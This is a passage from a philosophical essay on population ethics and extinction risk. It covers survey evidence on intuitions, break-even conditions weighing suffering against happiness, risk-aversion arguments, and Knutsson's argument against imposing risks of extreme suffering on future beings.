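The surveys help test claims about what most people think. Parfit's prediction holds up well, but the claim that nearly everyone shares the procreation asymmetry now looks doubtful. However, an average can describe a view that few people hold. In the experiment with equally intense states, the average answer was 62%, while the most common was 51%. For this reason, the second Unjournal evaluator, who is anonymous, objects to saying that "people believe" in a particular exchange rate.

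Some participants also struggled with the questions. According to the second evaluator's comments, which Reinstein quotes, fewer than half the participants in one experiment recognised that two populations had the same total happiness. In the experiment about civilisations, the median participant said an unhappy civilisation should ideally have 100 people, when zero would seem the obvious answer. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) adds that the utilitarian framework leaves out important parts of human flourishing. The researchers often excluded people who rejected their assumptions, and some of those people may have had good reasons.

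One response is to trust people who think harder. Spears used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, as did Schubert and colleagues. People who did well on it were more likely to reject the asymmetry and to agree with Parfit about extinction. Spears also found that solving the puzzles beforehand made participants more likely to count a good life as a reason to have a child. He draws on the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that we should rely less on automatic reactions when a problem is unfamiliar, as choices about the size of future populations are.

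This is some reason to distrust quick answers, but it doesn't show that the total view is correct. Arithmetic puzzles may encourage people to treat ethics as arithmetic, which opponents of the total view dispute. Someone can also reflect carefully and still conclude, as Frick does, that we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy.

Answers that change with the wording can be a sign of confusion, but they aren't always. In Spears's surveys, people who read about the good life before the bad one were more likely to accept the asymmetry, though the order can't affect whether it is true. But the description of utopia gave Schubert and colleagues' participants new information about what extinction would prevent. They were right to take it into account on the total view, but it should have made no difference on the equivalence view, because the same number of people die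 however good the future would have been.

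## When preventing extinction makes vast suffering possible

The survey participants who read about utopia knew how the future would go if humanity survived, but in reality nobody knows. Our descendants might build a civilisation far happier than ours, or one in which trillions of people or animals live in agony. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely.

### The break-even condition

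Suppose that if humanity survives, the future will be terrible with probability *q* and good otherwise. The good future contains *G* units of happiness and the terrible one *S* units of suffering, and *w* is again the weight on suffering. If extinction has a value of zero, survival is better in expectation when

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *w* × *S*

Dividing both sides by *q* × *S* gives the critical weight, above which survival is worse than extinction:

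critical *w* = (1 − *q*) × *G* ÷ (*q* × *S*)

| Probability of a terrible future | Critical *w* if *G* = *S* | Critical *w* if *G* = 10 × *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 9,990 |
| 1% | 99 | 990 |
| 10% | 9 | 90 |
| 50% | 1 | 10 |

If *G* equals *S*, someone who sets *w* at 20 should therefore want humanity to survive when *q* is 1% but not when it is 10%. If the suffering in the terrible future has lexical priority, there is no critical weight, and any chance of that future is too high.

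The deaths in an extinction make it somewhat worse than zero, but they hardly affect the result if the future is astronomically large. Suffering in the good future matters more. Suppose the good future has 100 units of happiness and one of suffering, the terrible future has 100 units of suffering, and *q* is 1%. Expected happiness is 99 units and expected suffering is 1.99, about half of it from the good future, so the critical weight falls from 99 to about 50.

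The condition doesn't depend on how much we can reduce the risk of extinction, because a smaller reduction adds proportionally less probability to both futures.

### Buying lottery tickets

In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, each one a possible future. A tiny share of the tickets win a utopia that almost everyone would welcome. Others win a vast amount of happiness along with some serious suffering, and the worst bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. The more someone cares about suffering compared with happiness, the less attractive the lottery becomes. Such a person would do better to remove bad tickets than to buy more.

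The comparison leads to the same break-even condition. Preventing extinction is good by a person's values only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds the ratio at which that person thinks happiness makes up for suffering. Some prominent supporters of effective altruism privately told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. At that ratio, almost anyone with a finite *w* would consider preventing extinction good.

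Althaus and Gloor think this estimate is far too high. They still expect more happiness than suffering, plausibly quite a bit more, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count about equally. Their main objection is that such a confident forecast leaves no room for mistakes or for causes of suffering that nobody has thought of. When *G* equals *S*, a ratio of a million to one means that *q* is about one in a million. But suppose there is a 0.1% chance that our whole picture of the future is wrong, and that if it is, good and terrible futures are equally likely. Then *q* is at least 0.05%, and the ratio is no higher than about 2,000 to one.

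A lottery can be worth entering even when most of its tickets are bad. If one ticket in ten is worth +100 and the other nine are worth −1 each, the average is +9.1. Althaus and Gloor likewise suspect that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures, so the typical future may be much worse than the average. Unlike someone who buys a lottery ticket, we would also be gambling with other people's lives.

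### Priorities for people who mainly want to prevent bad outcomes

For someone who cares mostly about suffering, the worst possible futures matter far more than the others. Turning a future much like today into a paradise would prevent far less suffering on average than making astronomical suffering slightly less likely. Such a person can hope for utopia and still think their efforts should go toward reducing that risk.

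People who give priority to preventing astronomical suffering may still have reason to prevent other catastrophes. Most pandemics and nuclear wars terrible enough to destroy civilisation would probably leave survivors, who might rebuild it and eventually settle space. The catastrophe would then only delay the risk of astronomical suffering, and the rebuilt civilisation might have crueller values or more arms races.

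Suppose our present civilisation has a 10% chance of leading to a terrible future. If a catastrophe strikes, survivors have a 90% chance of rebuilding, and a rebuilt civilisation has a 12% chance of leading to a terrible future. The catastrophe would then raise the probability of such a future from 10% to 0.9 × 12%, or 10.8%, so even someone who cares only about suffering should want to prevent it. If the rebuilt civilisation were no worse than ours, the probability would fall to 9%, and that person would have a reason not to prevent the catastrophe. Nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth. Measures that only help survivors rebuild, such as stores of seeds and tools, look worse from this perspective, because they make a rebuilt civilisation more likely, and that civilisation might be the one most likely to lead to a terrible future.

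Unlike other causes of extinction, an artificial intelligence that killed us might settle space itself and create minds that suffer. Preventing this type of extinction could therefore also reduce astronomical suffering. But partly succeeding at giving an AI our values could be worse than failing completely. A system with goals unrelated to ours might have little use for conscious minds, while one that almost shared our values might fill galaxies with unhappy ones.

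Some people argue that even those who think survival might be bad should want to keep humanity's options open. Our descendants will know more than we do, and if they conclude that happiness can't outweigh the suffering that space settlement would bring, they can decide against it. This is a good reason to value survival if careful and compassionate people will be in charge. But such people would probably avoid most terrible futures anyway. Being able to decide later is least useful if humanity loses control of events or cruel people take power, and those are the cases where the danger is greatest.

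### The case that survival is better on average

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, ask whether efforts to prevent extinction do more good than harm once we take bad futures into account. Their case has six main premises:

1. What happens over the next billions of years matters, and we should aim for what we would value after careful reflection.
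2. Creating beings with positive welfare is good, and creating beings with negative welfare is bad.
3. Our descendants will tend to have values we would approve of, and the technology to act on them.
4. If humanity dies out, others might settle space and make it worse than our descendants would.
5. Our descendants might relieve suffering that would otherwise continue without them.
6. Measures against extinction usually reduce other catastrophes too, and encourage cooperation between countries.

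The first two are moral claims, and supporters of the procreation asymmetry reject the second. The other four are guesses about what would happen, based on varying amounts of evidence. The fourth and fifth matter especially to suffering-focused readers, because they could be reasons to favour survival even if happiness counts for nothing.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz support the third premise by pointing out that most people's wishes for others seem kind. They also expect factory farming to disappear or become more humane as people come to care more about animals. But someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any great increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming grew enormously over the next century. Artificial minds might seem even stranger to us than chickens do, which might make them even harder to care about.

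#### Other colonisers

The fourth premise changes the break-even condition, because extinction may not lead to an empty universe. Aliens might settle our part of space, or another intelligent species might evolve on Earth. Suppose that human settlement has a 10% chance of causing astronomical suffering. Suppose also that if we die out, there is a 30% chance that another species takes our place, and a 50% chance that such a replacement causes as much suffering as we would have in the terrible case. Extinction then leads to a 15% chance of astronomical suffering, so even a strict negative utilitarian should prefer human survival.

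If the chance of replacement is only 10%, the figure falls to 5% and the conclusion reverses. We have seen no sign of other civilisations in space, which is some reason to think this chance is low. We also have little reason to think aliens would be crueller than our descendants. The premise shows why someone who cares only about suffering need not favour extinction, but it is hard to give the premise much weight in either direction.

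#### Relieving existing suffering

Wild animals are the main example for the fifth premise. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues point out that if a pandemic or a nuclear winter killed every human, fish, birds and small crustaceans would probably survive. If most of them have bad lives, our extinction would leave them to suffer for hundreds of millions of years with nobody to help them.

However, it is unclear whether people will ever help wild animals on a large scale. Many environmentalists and conservationists oppose interfering with nature. People who settle other planets might also take animals with them, although Pilz and colleagues note that space missions have so far tried to avoid spreading life. The extinction of humans alone would affect animals very differently from the extinction of all life on Earth, so a single verdict on "preventing extinction" may be too simple.

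Before doing most of their research, Pilz and his co-authors had agreed to criticise Brauner and Grosse-Holz. Even so, Pilz concludes that preventing extinction is probably good. He thinks the expected value of the future depends mostly on its extremes, and that an advanced AI is much more likely to try to create something valuable than to create suffering. This plausibly gives total utilitarians a reason to favour survival. But even if the best extreme is fifty times as likely as an equally large bad one, someone who sets *w* at 100 will reach the opposite conclusion.

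The sixth premise seems the most likely of the four empirical premises to be true, since treaties that prevent nuclear wars also prevent many catastrophes short of extinction. But it is about particular measures, so it doesn't show that survival itself is good.

### Aversion to risk

So far, the arguments against survival have depended on giving suffering extra weight or on believing that terrible futures are quite likely. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues from risk aversion instead. He counts pain and pleasure equally and assumes that a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one.

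The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person need not weight outcomes by their probabilities alone, and may give more weight to the worse ones and less to the better ones. On her theory, the weight of an outcome is

*R*(chance of doing at least that well) − *R*(chance of doing better)

where *R* is a function that describes a person's attitude to risk. If *R*(*x*) = *x*, the weights are just the probabilities. If *R*(*x*) = *x*¹·⁵, the person is moderately risk-averse. For example, a 50% chance of saving 100 people, with no one saved otherwise, is worth as much to them as saving about 35 people for certain.

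Pettigrew imagines four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life. The last column gives the weights for *R*(*x*) = *x*¹·⁵.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight if risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
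| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 6.7 million |

He then compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. A donation to the Happy Future Fund has an expected value of about a billion years of extremely happy life. But the risk-averse weights make the miserable future count nearly five times as much as the happy one. A moderately risk-averse person should then rank the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second, and the Happy Future Fund last.

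Pettigrew presents this as a consequence of combining the total view with Buchak's theory, not as a recommendation. He expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the total view or consequentialist ethics, and he remains neutral about which conclusion to draw.

The result holds for a wide range of extinction probabilities, but it depends on the long happy future being extremely unlikely. Suppose instead that the long happy future has a probability of one in 1,000 and the long miserable future one in 100,000. The odds are still a hundred to one, but the happy future now has about twice the weight of the miserable one, and the same risk-averse person should prefer the Happy Future Fund. With *x*¹·⁵ and these odds, the preference switches when the happy future's probability reaches roughly one in 10,000. I doubt that anyone can estimate that probability well enough to say whether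 it is above or below this threshold.

#### Other people's attitudes to risk

Pettigrew also suggests that even people who don't mind risk might have to act cautiously for the sake of those who do. In his example, eight hikers are roped together on a mountain. Their leader can attempt a dangerous climb to the summit or turn back, and has no time to consult the others. Three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and more generally that we should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more risk-averse when our choices may harm other people. If many future people will be risk-averse, this principle might require everyone to prefer extinction. Mogensen explains that Buchak herself thinks we should avoid risk by default when our decisions mostly affect future people.

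Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that the leader should turn back because she may not expose the others to serious harm without their consent. This explanation doesn't require her to adopt their attitudes to risk. It also explains why we may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of cash without asking how they feel about gambling, since the worst outcome is that the friend wins nothing.

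They also argue that Pettigrew's principle breaks down when our choices affect who will exist. Suppose you can have a child now, who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. Or you can wait and have a different child, who will certainly be satisfied with life but will grow up to love risk. Once born, the cautious child's attitude to risk would favour having waited, while the other child's would favour having taken the gamble, so the principle implies that whichever you choose, you should have chosen the other.

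#### Whether extinction would reduce the risk

Even if we should be risk-averse, it doesn't follow that we should work for extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that we could try to prevent the miserable future directly, for instance by reducing the danger of permanent totalitarianism. If two measures lower the probability of the miserable future equally, the one that makes happy or mediocre futures more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever our attitude to risk. In Pettigrew's own tests, too, a person whose *R* is *x*¹·⁵ soon prefers the Happy Future Fund if donations also improve whatever future we have.

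Trying to bring about extinction could also backfire. A voluntary end to humanity would require everyone to stop having children, which even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement doesn't expect. Violent attempts would cause immense suffering, and failed ones might leave survivors in a poorer and more hostile world. The Quiet End Foundation is imaginary, and probably no charity like it could exist.

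Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that avoiding risk can conflict with avoiding suffering. In their example, there is a 70% chance that two planets will both become utopias and a 30% chance that both will become dystopias. Humanity is so risk-averse that it considers this gamble unacceptable on any planet. It can die out now, or wait in case it finds a way to prevent civilisation on the other planet. There is a 50% chance that this will be possible, so waiting halves the probability that the other planet becomes a dystopia, from 30% to 15%. But if a planetary utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and *R*(*x*) = *x*², dying out now scores higher (−2) than waiting (−15.5).

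Someone who gives suffering extra weight and uses ordinary expected value would find the gamble unacceptable only when *w* is above 7 ÷ 3, and at any such weight they would wait for a chance to prevent it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether the example is a good reason to reject Buchak's theory, but the example suggests that people who worry about suffering shouldn't assume a risk-averse rule will serve their purposes.

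### Measures that serve several aims

Althaus and Gloor distinguish measures that make survival more likely from measures that make the future better if we survive. Disaster shelters mainly affect survival, while greater global stability probably makes both extinction and terrible futures less likely. This fits Knutsson's expectation that preventing the most dangerous wars would help against all four kinds of bad outcome.

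An example with invented numbers shows when people with different values can agree. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and *q* is 10%. The overall probability is then 72% for a good future and 8% for a terrible one. Shelters raise the chance of survival to 81%. Preventing a major war also raises it to 81%, and lowers *q* to 9%. A campaign against permanent dictatorship lowers *q* to 9% but leaves the chance of survival at 80%. The last two columns assume that *G* and *S* are both 100.

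| Measure | Good future | Terrible future | Gain at *w* = 1 | Gain at *w* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters | 72.9% | 8.1% | 0.8 | −1.1 |
| Preventing a war | 73.7% | 7.3% | 2.4 | 15.9 |
| Preventing dictatorship | 72.8% | 7.2% | 1.6 | 16.8 |

Preventing the war is better at every weight, because it makes the good future more likely and the terrible one less likely. Even someone who thinks survival is worse than extinction can therefore support it. But a measure that only slightly improves survivors' prospects can still make a terrible future more likely overall. If preventing the war lowered *q* only to 9.9%, the overall probability of a terrible future would rise from 8% to about 8.02%, and people who set *w* above about 52 should oppose it.

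People can also agree on how to reduce suffering in a mostly happy future. If 99% of people had wonderful lives and 1% suffered from a disease with no known cure, almost everyone would welcome a cure, but very few would want to prevent the suffering by preventing the whole civilisation from existing.

Althaus and Gloor recommend that people who focus on suffering cooperate with those who want humanity to have a long future in space, and work on what could go wrong in that future instead of opposing it. This compromise can benefit both sides. Someone who is unsure how much weight suffering deserves has a further reason to prefer measures that are good across a range of weights.

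Shared measures make the exact value of *w* less important, but it still affects how we should divide a limited budget. In the example, preventing war does the most good at *w* = 1, while preventing dictatorship does the most at *w* = 20, and the order changes at about *w* = 10. If both cost the same and we can afford only one, people who approve of both still have to decide how much suffering matters compared with happiness. They disagree more sharply about shelters, which some would fund and others would spend money to prevent.

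## Imposing the risk of extreme suffering for others' benefit

At *w* = 1, disaster shelters seemed worth building because they added more expected happiness than expected suffering. That calculation leaves out who would be happy and who would suffer. Most of us would object to a factory owner who made a fortune by exposing a village to a dangerous chemical, even if he gained more than the villagers could expect to lose. Similarly, someone who gives suffering no extra weight might still object to making some people risk extreme suffering so that others can flourish.

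### Who bears the risk and who gains

Risky acts are hard to judge by their actual results. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, describes an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it, although there is a 50% chance that the bridge will collapse. If the bridge holds and only results matter, he did the right thing, but he couldn't have known this when he decided. Expected value is more useful in advance, but it doesn't distinguish between a danger to the engineer himself and an equal danger to a lorry driver who knows nothing about it.

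Philosophers who study the ethics of risk think the distinction between taking a risk oneself and imposing it on others is important. In *Risk*, Hansson (2013) lists questions such as when we may expose others to a risk, whether their consent justifies it, and what makes a distribution of risks fair. He and Hélène Hermansson had earlier proposed a model with three parties: those who face a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide. Imposing a risk seems especially bad when the deciders also take the benefit and others bear the danger. In an example that Knutsson borrows from Hansson, I risk your life to make a fortune for myself. That is not comparable to an old hermit going for a swim, knowing that he might drown and that nobody else would be affected.

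Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, although other considerations can override it. An absolute right would rule out driving. In 2003 he proposed that we may expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Cars endanger a pedestrian, for example, but she may also travel in them and eat food that lorries deliver. We owe each exposed person such a justification, so it isn't enough that somebody else gains more than that person loses.

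Christian Munthe thinks that creating a risk always counts morally against an action, and that harms count for more than benefits when we decide whether the risk is justified. Someone who stores explosives carelessly in a block of flats has acted irresponsibly, even if the explosives never go off.

### Benefits that prevent nothing bad

In a 1999 article, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that harming someone without their consent is much harder to justify when it only gives them a pure benefit than when it protects them from a greater harm. A pure benefit is one that does not remove or reduce anything bad.

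Magnusson (2022) illustrates this in *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism* with an unconscious patient who has a serious head injury. Surgeons may open his skull without his consent if this is necessary to save him, even though the operation could kill or paralyse him. They may not run such risks to make an unconscious patient more intelligent or better looking. In both cases, the patient who faces the risk also stands to gain, so the difference seems to depend on the type of benefit.

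Knutsson describes a case in which pedestrians bear a risk for someone else's benefit. We find a badly injured person who will be in chronic pain unless she gets treatment soon. We drive her to hospital faster than usual, which slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. This seems right if there is a good chance of sparing her the pain. But it would be unjustifiable to expose pedestrians to the risk of severe injury by driving the same way only to make a passenger's pleasure more intense.

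We may think we should slow down because the pleasure is too small. Chronic pain can last for decades, while we naturally imagine a pleasure that lasts for an evening. If the drive would give the passenger forty years of bliss, it is less obvious that we should slow down. Another possible explanation is Ord's suspicion that many intuitions about suffering are really about helping the worst off, since the injured person is much worse off than someone who is already enjoying herself. However, this second explanation wouldn't help a defender of risky expansion into space, because the worst-off people in the future would be the victims of extreme suffering, and people who never exist aren't badly off at all.

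Everyday driving is a better reason for doubt. Driving to a concert or the beach puts pedestrians in some danger, but few of us think people should stay at home instead. Knutsson notes that entertainment may not be a pure benefit, because it can relieve boredom. But it would be strange if a happy family could justify a trip to the beach only by saying they would otherwise be bored. Hansson's idea of a fair system better explains why such trips are acceptable, since most pedestrians also make them. A pure benefit can apparently justify a small risk to others when everyone shares the risks and benefits.

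### Knutsson's argument

Knutsson applies these ideas to the project of filling the future with happy lives. He doesn't set out his reasoning in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. Trying to create vast positive value, for instance by settling space, exposes future beings to a risk of extreme suffering.
2. These beings can't consent.
3. The ones who would suffer are not the ones who would flourish, because very different futures contain different individuals.
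4. The happiness of those who flourish would be a pure benefit.
5. It is especially hard to justify exposing someone to a risk of great harm without their consent for somebody else's pure benefit.

He concludes that we should generally try to create value or prevent extinction only in ways that reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least don't increase it. Whatever the value of *w*, disaster shelters don't meet this condition because they make a terrible future slightly more likely, but preventing a major war can.

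The argument doesn't depend on Knutsson's doubts about whether positive welfare exists. Someone can think happiness is wonderful and still object to obtaining it by putting others at risk of extreme suffering. Knutsson compares imposing that risk for an impersonal value to accepting misery and death among innocent people for national glory.

He also worries about our motives. A person who finds meaning in being part of a grand cosmic project chooses the project and benefits from it, while future beings bear the risk. The same may be true of the doctor in Scheffler's example, who needs later generations to continue her work.

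These cases differ in who faces the risk and who stands to gain:

| Case | Who faces the risk | Who could gain | Actual consent | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermit's swim | Hermit | Hermit | Yes | Exercise and enjoyment |
| Emergency brain surgery | Patient | Patient | No | Survival |
| Fast drive to hospital | Pedestrians | Injured person | No | Avoiding chronic pain |
| Fast drive for pleasure | Pedestrians | Passenger | No | More intense pleasure |
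| Having a child | Child | Child and parents | Impossible | A good life |
| Settling space | Future beings | Mostly other future beings | Impossible | Happy lives |

The fifth premise is only that such risks are hard to justify. Knutsson's conclusion also requires that vast happiness is generally not enough to justify them. A supporter of the total view will answer that 10²³ happy lives are a better reason than a passenger's pleasure. Knutsson thinks larger benefits to others are not enough by themselves, but he doesn't say how large a risk they could justify, so his argument shifts the burden of proof without making clear exactly what would meet it.

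### Whether anyone could consent for future people

People who don't exist yet can't give us permission. This is true of nearly everything we do for future people, including protecting forests and storing nuclear waste safely, so a lack of consent can't be decisive by itself, though it matters when the possible harm is great.

Pruss (2026), in *Antinatalism and proxy consent*, points out that when a patient can't consent, we accept consent from someone else, usually the parents if the patient is a child. Parents could perhaps also consent to their child's existence. This reply is more convincing for a family than for a civilisation, because a proxy is supposed to decide for the good of one particular patient. If we consent on behalf of everyone who might live in the next billion years, we have to weigh some people's happiness against other people's agony, and no proxy acting only for the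 victims would consent.

We could instead ask what future people would accept if they didn't know which lives they would have. In a civilisation where one life in a thousand is terrible, many might accept a 0.1% chance of misery for a 99.9% chance of happiness. Others, like Pettigrew's cautious hikers, would refuse. But if the whole future is terrible, a person born into it never had a chance of living in the good future. We would have to imagine asking people who will never exist, and their consent could hardly justify what happens to someone else.

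### Whether the victims and the beneficiaries are different people

Knutsson's third premise is most plausible when we compare two distant futures. Suppose that in the year 5000, one is a free society and the other is a permanent dictatorship that tortures its subjects. Hardly anyone born in one would have been born in the other, so the dictatorship's victims can't console themselves that they might have been lucky.

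The premise is weaker for the near future. A girl born next year might live to see either outcome, so she faces the danger but might also benefit.

It is also weaker for a mixed future in which happy and miserable people live side by side. The people who end up miserable are not the ones who end up happy, but each of them may have started life with a very good chance of happiness, like the settlers in Roberts's example, and so faced a risk for the sake of their own possible happiness. That would not be true of animals bred for cages or artificial minds created for painful work, because they would never have had much chance of a good life.

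The first premise can also fail, for example if another species would replace us and cause at least as much suffering. Human survival would then not increase the overall risk.

### Whether people can complain about what created them

Different futures contain different people, which supports Knutsson's third premise. But this also seems to weaken the victims' complaint, because of the non-identity problem.

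In *Protecting the Unconceived*, Peters describes how this problem arises with reproductive technologies. On the traditional analysis, a technology that unavoidably exposes children to injury doesn't harm them unless their lives are worse than not existing.

Under the traditional standard, the worst victims still have a complaint. Someone who experiences nothing but agony has a life worse than nothing, and as with Parfit's Sam, we don't need to imagine a better life they could have had to see this. But people who are tortured for a year and have good lives overall have no complaint under this standard, since they would not have had those lives otherwise.

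Some philosophers reject this restriction. Hereth and Ferrucci (2021), in *Here's not looking at you, kid*, argue that creating people will violate their right to physical security once they exist, even though nobody had that right at conception. Similarly, someone who hides a bomb under a school, set to explode in fifty years, wrongs children who have not yet been born. But those children presumably don't owe their existence to the bomb, so the example shows that we can wrong people before they exist but doesn't settle whether we can wrong them by the act that gives them a life they are glad to have.

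Vance argues in *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism* that even a life worth living can be one that nobody should have started, because of its high risk of severe harms. Many people who have survived something terrible would probably disagree that this is true of their own lives. Knutsson doesn't need such a broad claim, because the futures that worry him most contain many lives that are bad by any standard.

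### Ordinary procreation

Any child might have a terrible life, and no child agrees to take that risk. If Knutsson's argument also implied that nobody should have children, many readers would take this as a reason to reject it.

Magnusson tests three principles that would make procreation wrong because of the risks to the child. He wants an argument that doesn't depend on Benatar's asymmetry or on the claim that most lives are bad. He defines catastrophic harm as harm severe enough to make us question whether a life is worthwhile.

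#### High risks

The first principle forbids exposing people to a high risk of catastrophic harm without their consent. Benatar compares having a child to playing Russian roulette with the gun pointed at the child. With one bullet in six chambers, the risk would be about 17%. Magnusson replies that the probability of a life not worth living is usually far lower, and that parents can often estimate it from what they know about their society and themselves. The principle would rule out having a child in some cases, such as when the child would likely have a genetic disease incompatible with a minimally decent life.

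Benatar answers that as many as half of men and a third of women will develop cancer. To test whether cancer is catastrophic in the relevant sense, Magnusson imagines a drug that will very probably cure a patient but will make him forget his family and friends forever. Refusing the drug seems reasonable, and if it is, other things in the patient's life can be valuable enough to make up for a very serious illness.

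#### Any risk at all

The second principle forbids imposing any risk of catastrophic harm, however small. Matti Häyry argues that parents should choose the option with the best worst outcome. He concludes that they should remain childless, because a child's life could be worse than nothing, whereas the worst outcome of not having a child is zero. John Rawls used a similar rule for people who choose their society's institutions without knowing what position they will occupy in it or how likely each position is, but parents know more than these people do. Magnusson also objects that the second principle would forbid driving, flying, surgery and even intimate relationships.

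#### Risks without a good enough reason

The third principle, which he bases on Shiffrin's work, permits exposing someone to a risk of catastrophic harm without their consent only if this is necessary to protect their essential interests, such as survival or freedom from extreme pain. Emergency surgery meets this condition, but creating a child can't, because nobody's essential interests are harmed if the child never exists.

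Magnusson thinks only this one of the three could succeed, but he finds possible exceptions. His example is Aurora, a musical prodigy whose parents send her to a demanding school. The training gives her the chance to become a great pianist, but she might end up lonely and miserable, and she would have been fine without it. If it is permissible for her parents to take this risk, a large pure benefit can sometimes justify a risk of serious harm to the person who stands to benefit. The example is imperfect because a miserable childhood is usually much less bad than a life of agony.

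In *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, Magnusson (2026) considers replies that parents can make up for the harm by fulfilling duties of compensation, or by doing enough to minimise it. He finds these replies less persuasive than they first appear and thinks the consent-based argument remains a serious challenge to having children.

Knutsson's argument is easier to limit to large projects. *Against Anti-natalism* describes a girl who falls at a playground, scratches her knee and is soon ready for another adventure. The girl who gets hurt also has the happy life, whereas in Knutsson's case one group of people may suffer horribly for the happiness of another. Someone can therefore accept his argument and still think it is acceptable for parents to have children with good prospects.

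If millions of couples in each generation act on that permission and have children, humanity survives and may eventually settle space. Together they make astronomical suffering possible, though each couple adds almost nothing to the risk. Knutsson may not find this troubling, since he regards not creating new beings as an exceptionally effective way to prevent personal disasters. Other readers will have to explain why people may knowingly keep humanity going by having children, but not by adopting a policy to do so.

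### Existing people who don't want to die

So far, the argument has treated preventing extinction as a way to create happy lives. But a vaccine against a pandemic that would kill everyone would also save the eight billion people who already exist. If death is a harm, saving them is not a pure benefit, and Knutsson's fourth premise doesn't apply.

Suppose a government refused to deflect an asteroid because our descendants might cause astronomical suffering. Eight billion people would die without their consent so that others could avoid harm. *Not all extinctions are equal* lists consent and the legitimacy of the decision among five features that matter in judging how humanity goes extinct. Extinction because everyone freely chose to stay childless does much better on both than extinction because a government let an asteroid hit.

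The fast drive to hospital doesn't support letting the asteroid hit either. It is permissible to drive fast and slightly increase the danger to pedestrians to save somebody from chronic pain, but it doesn't follow that we may let all the pedestrians die to lower the chance that others will suffer later. Knutsson, who would treat involuntary extinction roughly like any other mass death, accepts that failing to prevent deaths can lead to personal disasters.

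However, he finds something selfish in a group that preserves itself by exposing future beings to great harm. One of Magnusson's examples suggests a defence of such a group. A live grenade comes through your window, and you throw it back into the street to protect your family, although it may hit someone outside. This can be permissible on views that allow people to favour themselves and those close to them. But there must be a limit, since most of us would not let you throw the grenade into a crowded school. If the expected number of future victims is astronomical, a right to protect themselves may not justify existing people in imposing the risk.

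Saving people who exist also doesn't require creating more. We could deflect the asteroid, and everyone could then freely decide not to have children. In practice most survivors would want children, but the case helps separate two reasons for preventing extinction. The lives of existing people can justify deflecting the asteroid, even if the happiness of future people can't justify putting others at risk.

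### Acts and omissions

A critic could say that a government that ignores an asteroid merely fails to help, while one that settles space actively puts others at risk. Knutsson thinks omissions may sometimes matter less morally. For example, an adult who decides not to have a fourth child doesn't seem to impose on others any dangers that child would have reduced. But an inspector who skips checks on an aeroplane is responsible for the danger to its passengers. Knutsson mentions the distinction, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

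Deciding not to settle space seems similar to not having the fourth child, because nobody exists who has a right to be created. Leaving the asteroid alone is more like skipping the safety checks, at least for a government whose job includes protecting its citizens.

The distinction can also help people who want humanity to survive. If a doctor saves a child who grows up to be a murderer, the doctor hasn't killed anyone. Similarly, if we deflect the asteroid and our descendants build a civilisation based on torture, they will be the torturers. We would still share some responsibility if we could foresee this, just as someone who leaves explosives where children play can't put all the blame on the child who lights them. But our responsibility seems smaller when the danger depends on many free choices over thousands of years, and when we saved people for their own sake.

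### Whether a small enough risk is permissible

Most of us accept tiny risks to others without thinking about them. Whether a risk is small enough to be acceptable seems to depend on why we impose it. In another of Magnusson's cases, pressing a button has a one in ten billion chance of giving a stranger a severe electric shock. If there is no reason to press the button, even this tiny risk seems to be a reason not to. Air travel exposes passengers and people on the ground to much greater risks, but its benefits normally justify them, unless a storm or a mechanical fault makes a crash much more likely.

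Theories that require us to justify a risk to each person separately face a problem when very many people are exposed to it. Suppose 10²³ people will live in the Virgo Supercluster, and each has a one-in-ten-billion chance of a life of torture and an excellent chance of a happy life. It seems we could justify this risk to any one of them, yet the expected number of people tortured is ten trillion. If we refuse to add up other people's happiness to outweigh a victim's agony, it is unclear why we should add up tiny risks to many people. These theories could therefore permit suffering on an astronomical scale, even though they seem especially protective of individuals.

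One could reply that we should look at what will predictably happen instead of at each person's chances. In such a large civilisation, somebody will almost certainly live in torment, and it is little comfort to that person that nobody knew who it would be. But this reply would also count against vaccinating a billion children if we knew that the vaccine would kill one of them. We can defend the vaccination programme on the grounds that it protects the children from disease, but the settlers would mostly get pure benefits. The answer therefore depends again on whether happiness can justify a serious harm when nobody needs rescuing.

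Estimates of very small risks are also unreliable. Hansson notes that for people without expert knowledge, the possibility that the experts are mistaken can be the largest part of a risk. Suppose experts put the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that they are badly wrong and the real probability is 1%. The overall probability is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times higher than their estimate. Anyone who says that the risk of astronomical suffering is too small to matter has to allow for such mistakes. People who would let humanity die out to avoid that risk have to do the same, because eight billion people would certainly die to prevent suffering whose probability might have been misjudged.
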